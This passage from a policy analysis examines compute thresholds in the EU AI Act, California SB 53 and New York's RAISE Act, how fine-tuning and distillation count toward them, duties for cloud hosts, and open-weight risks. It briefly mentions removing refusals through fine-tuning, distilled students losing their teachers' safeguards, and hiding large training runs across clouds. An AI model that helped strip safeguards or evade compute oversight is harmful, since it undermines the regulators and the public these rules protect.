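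Physical limits could eventually hold back the largest runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A run of 1,000 days would need only 14,500 chips to match Grok 4, but at past growth rates the frontier would have grown about 80-fold by the time it finished. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* expects the time spent moving data between and within chips to limit runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, unless developers can train on much larger batches. If the leaders reached that limit and could not pass it, smaller developers could begin to catch up. But a run of that size would be 40 times as large as Grok 4's and would cost about $28 billion at the H100 rent used above.

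## What the split means for rules based on training compute

Because few developers can pay for the largest training runs, lawmakers can single them out by counting training FLOP. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that do this. These laws mostly miss the operators who later use the models, because running a model adds nothing to its training FLOP and fine-tuning or distilling it usually adds very little.

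### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider's duties then include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

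A lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and summarizing the training data. When the Commission explained the rule in 2025, at least 201 models were above this threshold, according to an Epoch AI count cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

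| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

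Amendments to New York's law signed in March 2026 removed its requirement for yearly independent audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now mainly requires published safety plans and incident reports, although large developers must also register and pay towards the regulator's costs.

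Lawmakers count FLOP partly because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and so can notify the EU before the model exists. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until after training.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology improves, though. Under the earlier H100 assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, far less than a frontier run. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

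A compute threshold can also miss a strong model. Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Amazon's own software-engineering test, but if Amazon trained it on 20 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, pretraining took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Pretraining would have exceeded the threshold with just over 30 trillion tokens. Later training also counts toward the threshold, so Ergo's total may be above it.

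### Operators and fine-tuners

A company that only hosts or uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, the provider is normally whoever developed the model and first made it available there. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale in the EU becomes the provider instead.

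Operators may still have duties under other rules. The AI Act separately regulates high-risk uses, such as some systems for hiring staff, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Mayer Brown (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 that should help providers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) decide whether a system is high-risk.

Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because it produces a changed model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP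 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The table applies the one-third rule to a hypothetical hospital and two examples from earlier sections. The hospital uses LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each. The estimate for INTELLECT-3 leaves out attention compute and assumes that every rollout was the maximum length.

| Modification | FLOP used | A third of the original training | Share of that limit |
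|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's letters | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | One 900,000th |
| Training on 800,000 teacher answers | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | One 750th |
| INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | One sixth |

The hospital would have to train the model on 6 trillion tokens to reach the limit with full fine-tuning, which would cost about $1.6 million under the earlier H100 assumptions. But an outside company would exceed the limit and become a provider if it spent as much compute on reinforcement learning for a downloaded model as was spent on pretraining it, the ratio xAI says it used for Grok 4. The Commission expects more modifiers to exceed the limit as they use more compute.

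A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce those risks.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous. Fine-tuning can teach a model a letter format or remove its refusals, and neither takes much computing. The Commission's broader test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle cover a small but harmful modification. Its guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the FAQ describes the figure as the specific test, so most modifiers will reasonably assume they are exempt.

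California and New York count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. A hospital's fine-tuned version of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be a frontier model. The hospital probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

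California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a California Assembly analysis, or about 20,000 times the compute of the run on 800,000 answers.

### Distilled models

When a student model is distilled from a teacher, the European Commission's count towards the 10²⁵ threshold includes the computing used to train the student's base model and to generate any private answers from the teacher, including discarded ones. It doesn't include the teacher's training. It also leaves out the generation of publicly available answers, because a developer may be unable to tell them from other text on the internet.

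Suppose a company generates 16 billion tokens with Ergo and trains a Qwen2.5-32B student on the best quarter, as before. Generating the answers takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and training takes 1.5 × 10²¹. Together they add less than 0.1 per cent to the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Alibaba used to train the base model. The student's total is about a third of the EU threshold, and it would barely change if the teacher had been trained with as much compute as Grok 4.

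The company can't calculate how much compute a closed teacher model used to generate the answers, because it doesn't know the model's size. The guidelines accept a best estimate within 30 per cent, but even that would be partly guesswork. The uncertainty rarely affects classification. If Claude used a trillion parameters for every token and each exchange had 1,000 output tokens, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

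Counting the teacher's training would cause the opposite problem. A clinic's small model for sorting letters could be classed with GPT-6 Astra because it had learned from Astra's answers. New York's original bill included cost thresholds to avoid this. According to the National Law Review, it covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million and its developer had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The distillation estimated earlier would cost about $200,000, even with Claude Fable as the teacher. The clause would therefore have covered large developers that made smaller versions of their own models, but few independent distillers. The final law has no distillation clause.

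### Regulating at pretraining

Supporters of compute thresholds can point out that few companies do the largest training runs. Kryś and colleagues add that governments can easily detect large centralised clusters. A threshold also spares small companies, which California's legislature gave as one of its aims.

But a dangerous model may not need a large training run of its own. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Distillation makes this more plausible, because Anthropic found that a student model can gain its teacher's skills without the teacher's safeguards. A compute threshold that covers the teacher's developer could still miss the company that trained the student.

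Supporters could reply that most student models still depend on a teacher and a base model from larger developers. Rules for those developers can affect what others can copy, for example by requiring tests before they publish a model's weights. This works only once for each model, since developers can't recall downloaded weights.

A developer could also hide a large run by dividing it between several clouds, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The law would still count the total FLOP, but each cloud company would see only a moderate-sized job. Cloud companies could look for regular data transfers between the parts, but they would have to share information, and a developer can vary the timing of transfers to disguise the pattern.

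### Duties for clouds and hosts

Regulators could instead set rules for the companies that supply computing power for running and modifying models. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments can intervene at several points, including the chips needed to run a published model at scale. A government could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, or to stop serving a customer who is causing harm. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rule for them would cover much of it.

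These companies often can't tell what a customer is doing. Removing a model's refusals can use the same chips for the same number of hours as teaching it to format letters. A cloud company could distinguish the two by inspecting the training data, but a hospital may be running its own model to keep such data private. A host that sells answers by the token handles the prompts and could check them for abuse, but it would need staff and software, which small hosts would find hardest to afford.

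Selling chips outright would weaken such rules further. Amazon can refuse to rent Trainium to a customer it suspects, but it may have little control over a system it has sold. Eight GPUs in a company's own building are enough to host Ergo or train the 32-billion-parameter student. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on checking customers and monitoring their use of rented chips was too slow to counter compute structuring.

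### Inference as a bottleneck

*The Inference Bottleneck*, by Besanson and Celani, is about competition rather than safety. They think a company that sells access to a leading model may gain power over the businesses that depend on it, especially if it also competes with them. The company can use that power without raising prices, by giving its own products faster answers or earlier access to new features, or by having its model choose the company's tools over a rival's.

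They would regulate an inference service only if three conditions hold: its customers would find it costly to switch, its owner competes with them, and the owner can treat them worse in ways other than price. The owner would then have three duties:

- give similar customers the same speed and reliability as its own products;
- keep records of how its model chooses between tools, for auditors to check;
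- offer similar buyers fair and non-discriminatory terms.

An auditor would measure the service repeatedly, comparing requests of the same kind from the same region and at the same service level. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap of more than 15 per cent that lasts for a week without a documented reason. Suppose 95 per cent of requests finish within 5 seconds for a developer's own coding assistant, but within 6 seconds for a start-up using the same model. The developer would have to explain that 20 per cent gap if it lasted a week. The auditor wouldn't need the model's weights or users' private data.

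The hardest part is deciding which explanations to accept. A developer's own product may be faster because it runs in the same building as the model or shares stored context with it, and the developer may restrict a feature to prevent abuse. Shortages make this harder. Cerebras, for example, lacked the capacity for a broad launch of OpenAI's fastest service. If OpenAI reserved the available wafers for its own products, an auditor would have to decide whether it was rationing sensibly or discriminating against rivals.

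American courts are also reluctant to make companies deal with competitors. The European Union already has fairness rules for large digital platforms, so such duties would fit more easily there.

Independent hosts may reduce the need for neutrality duties. If a start-up can move to an open-weight model at little cost, the first of the three conditions no longer holds. A start-up that needs the best closed model doesn't have that option.

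### More operators and more points of failure

An organisation that runs its own model is less exposed to another company's decisions, because it can keep using the model if the developer raises prices or closes the organisation's account. Spreading users over many operators also limits the damage from a single outage or faulty update. Kryś and colleagues add that wider access could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies.

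The drawback of open weights is that nobody can update every copy. When the developer of a closed model finds a weakness in its safeguards, it can correct the model on its own servers and block the accounts that exploited it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction, but each operator has to install it, and an operator that wants to keep the weakness can refuse.

Having more operators protects users who can switch after a failure, but it also gives a malicious person more chances to find a service with weak safeguards. If each operator independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious safeguard failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5 per cent with 5 operators and 98 per cent with 400. Most such failures would affect fewer people than a failure at OpenAI would, but that does little to limit the harm if a single unprotected copy is enough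 to help someone plan an attack.

Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. The same test can apply to open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models should be compared with what closed models will actually do for users. If a closed model can help with a cyberattack but refuses, an open-weight model that has the same skill and doesn't refuse adds a danger, even if closed models have had that skill for four months.
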